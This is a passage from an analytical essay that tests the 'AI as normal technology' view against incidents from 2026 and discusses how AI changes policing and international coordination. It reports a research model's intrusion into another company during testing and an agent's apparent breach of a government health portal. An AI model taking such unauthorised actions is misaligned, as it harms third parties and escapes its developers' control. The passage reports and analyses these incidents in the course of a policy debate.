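Some evidence supports them. Only a few of the roughly 30 targets in the espionage campaign were breached. Ordinary security may have protected the rest, though Anthropic may instead have banned the attackers before they finished. In the trial of AI help for novices, few people in either group completed the laboratory work, which also fits the view that much of the difficulty in making a biological weapon lies outside what the model provides.

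Narayanan and Kapoor's view of accidents is harder to reconcile with the events of 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during testing, before any organization could try the research model on minor tasks, and it harmed another company. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. If so, a careless company in one country can cause an accident in another. Their argument about local harm concerned the adoption of AI, and they mostly wanted regulators to focus on how people use it. The intrusion suggests that regulators also need to watch how companies develop it.

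Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that gradual adoption does not protect against misuse, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. A hospital may take years to change how it works, but an attacker can use a new model against it on the day the model comes out.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also depends heavily on competent government to fund defences, build warning systems and get information quickly to the people who need it. They write that America's capacity to do such things "has been hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism", and they call its record on resilience underwhelming. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, which sum up the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". Other countries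 may not be doing much better. Of the 24 countries, only six had stable arrangements for incident reporting and only seven for cross-border exercises, both of which are resilience measures.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, argues that the policy could be right even if the premise is wrong. AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies, and the paper argues that this makes it more important to keep improving defences.

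The disagreement is largely about how quickly defenders can respond and how much damage one successful attack does. A software company can release a fix within days, and a bank can refund a customer after a fraud. For harms like these, ordinary institutions with more money and better information seem a reasonable baseline. Resilience helps much less against a pathogen that could kill hundreds of millions of people before anyone had a vaccine, and Bostrom's questions about interception still matter most there.

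### How AI changes policing and coordination

AI is also changing what institutions can do, so a description of governance in 2026 may soon be out of date. AI can help the police and the companies that do some police work. For example, Anthropic found the 832 accounts partly through automated safeguards, and no team of people could read every conversation a popular chatbot has.

But AI also helps attackers. According to WDBO, Anthropic says that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year ago. People who work alone are harder to police because they have no accomplices who might inform on them.

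Policing can therefore improve while people become less safe. Suppose 100 people are able and willing to carry out an attack, and the police stop 90 per cent of them, so 10 succeed. AI then doubles the number of capable attackers every year, while every two years better detection halves the share who succeed. After four years, the police stop 97.5 per cent of 1,600 attackers, but 40 succeed. An estimate for 2030 that assumes existing practices will continue, like the business-as-usual scenario in the Delphi study, has to allow for those practices working much better or worse by then.

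The effect on coordination is just as uncertain. Rivals find it easier to keep an agreement if each can check on the other, and the World Internet Conference recommends exploring technical methods of doing this, such as hardware that can prove what it is running and audits that don't expose private data. But the United States and China both see AI as a strategic advantage. As the technology becomes more valuable, each side gains more by cheating and will want to show inspectors less.

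AI can also strengthen policing in ways that few people would welcome. Some of the operations that Anthropic shut down in 2026 had tried to use Claude for state surveillance. Anthropic classed these as misuse, but a government that monitors its population more effectively may also have moved a little further from Bostrom's default condition. An analyst who measured only the capacity for preventive policing would record such monitoring as an improvement in governance, even though it would count as misuse in a list of AI harms.
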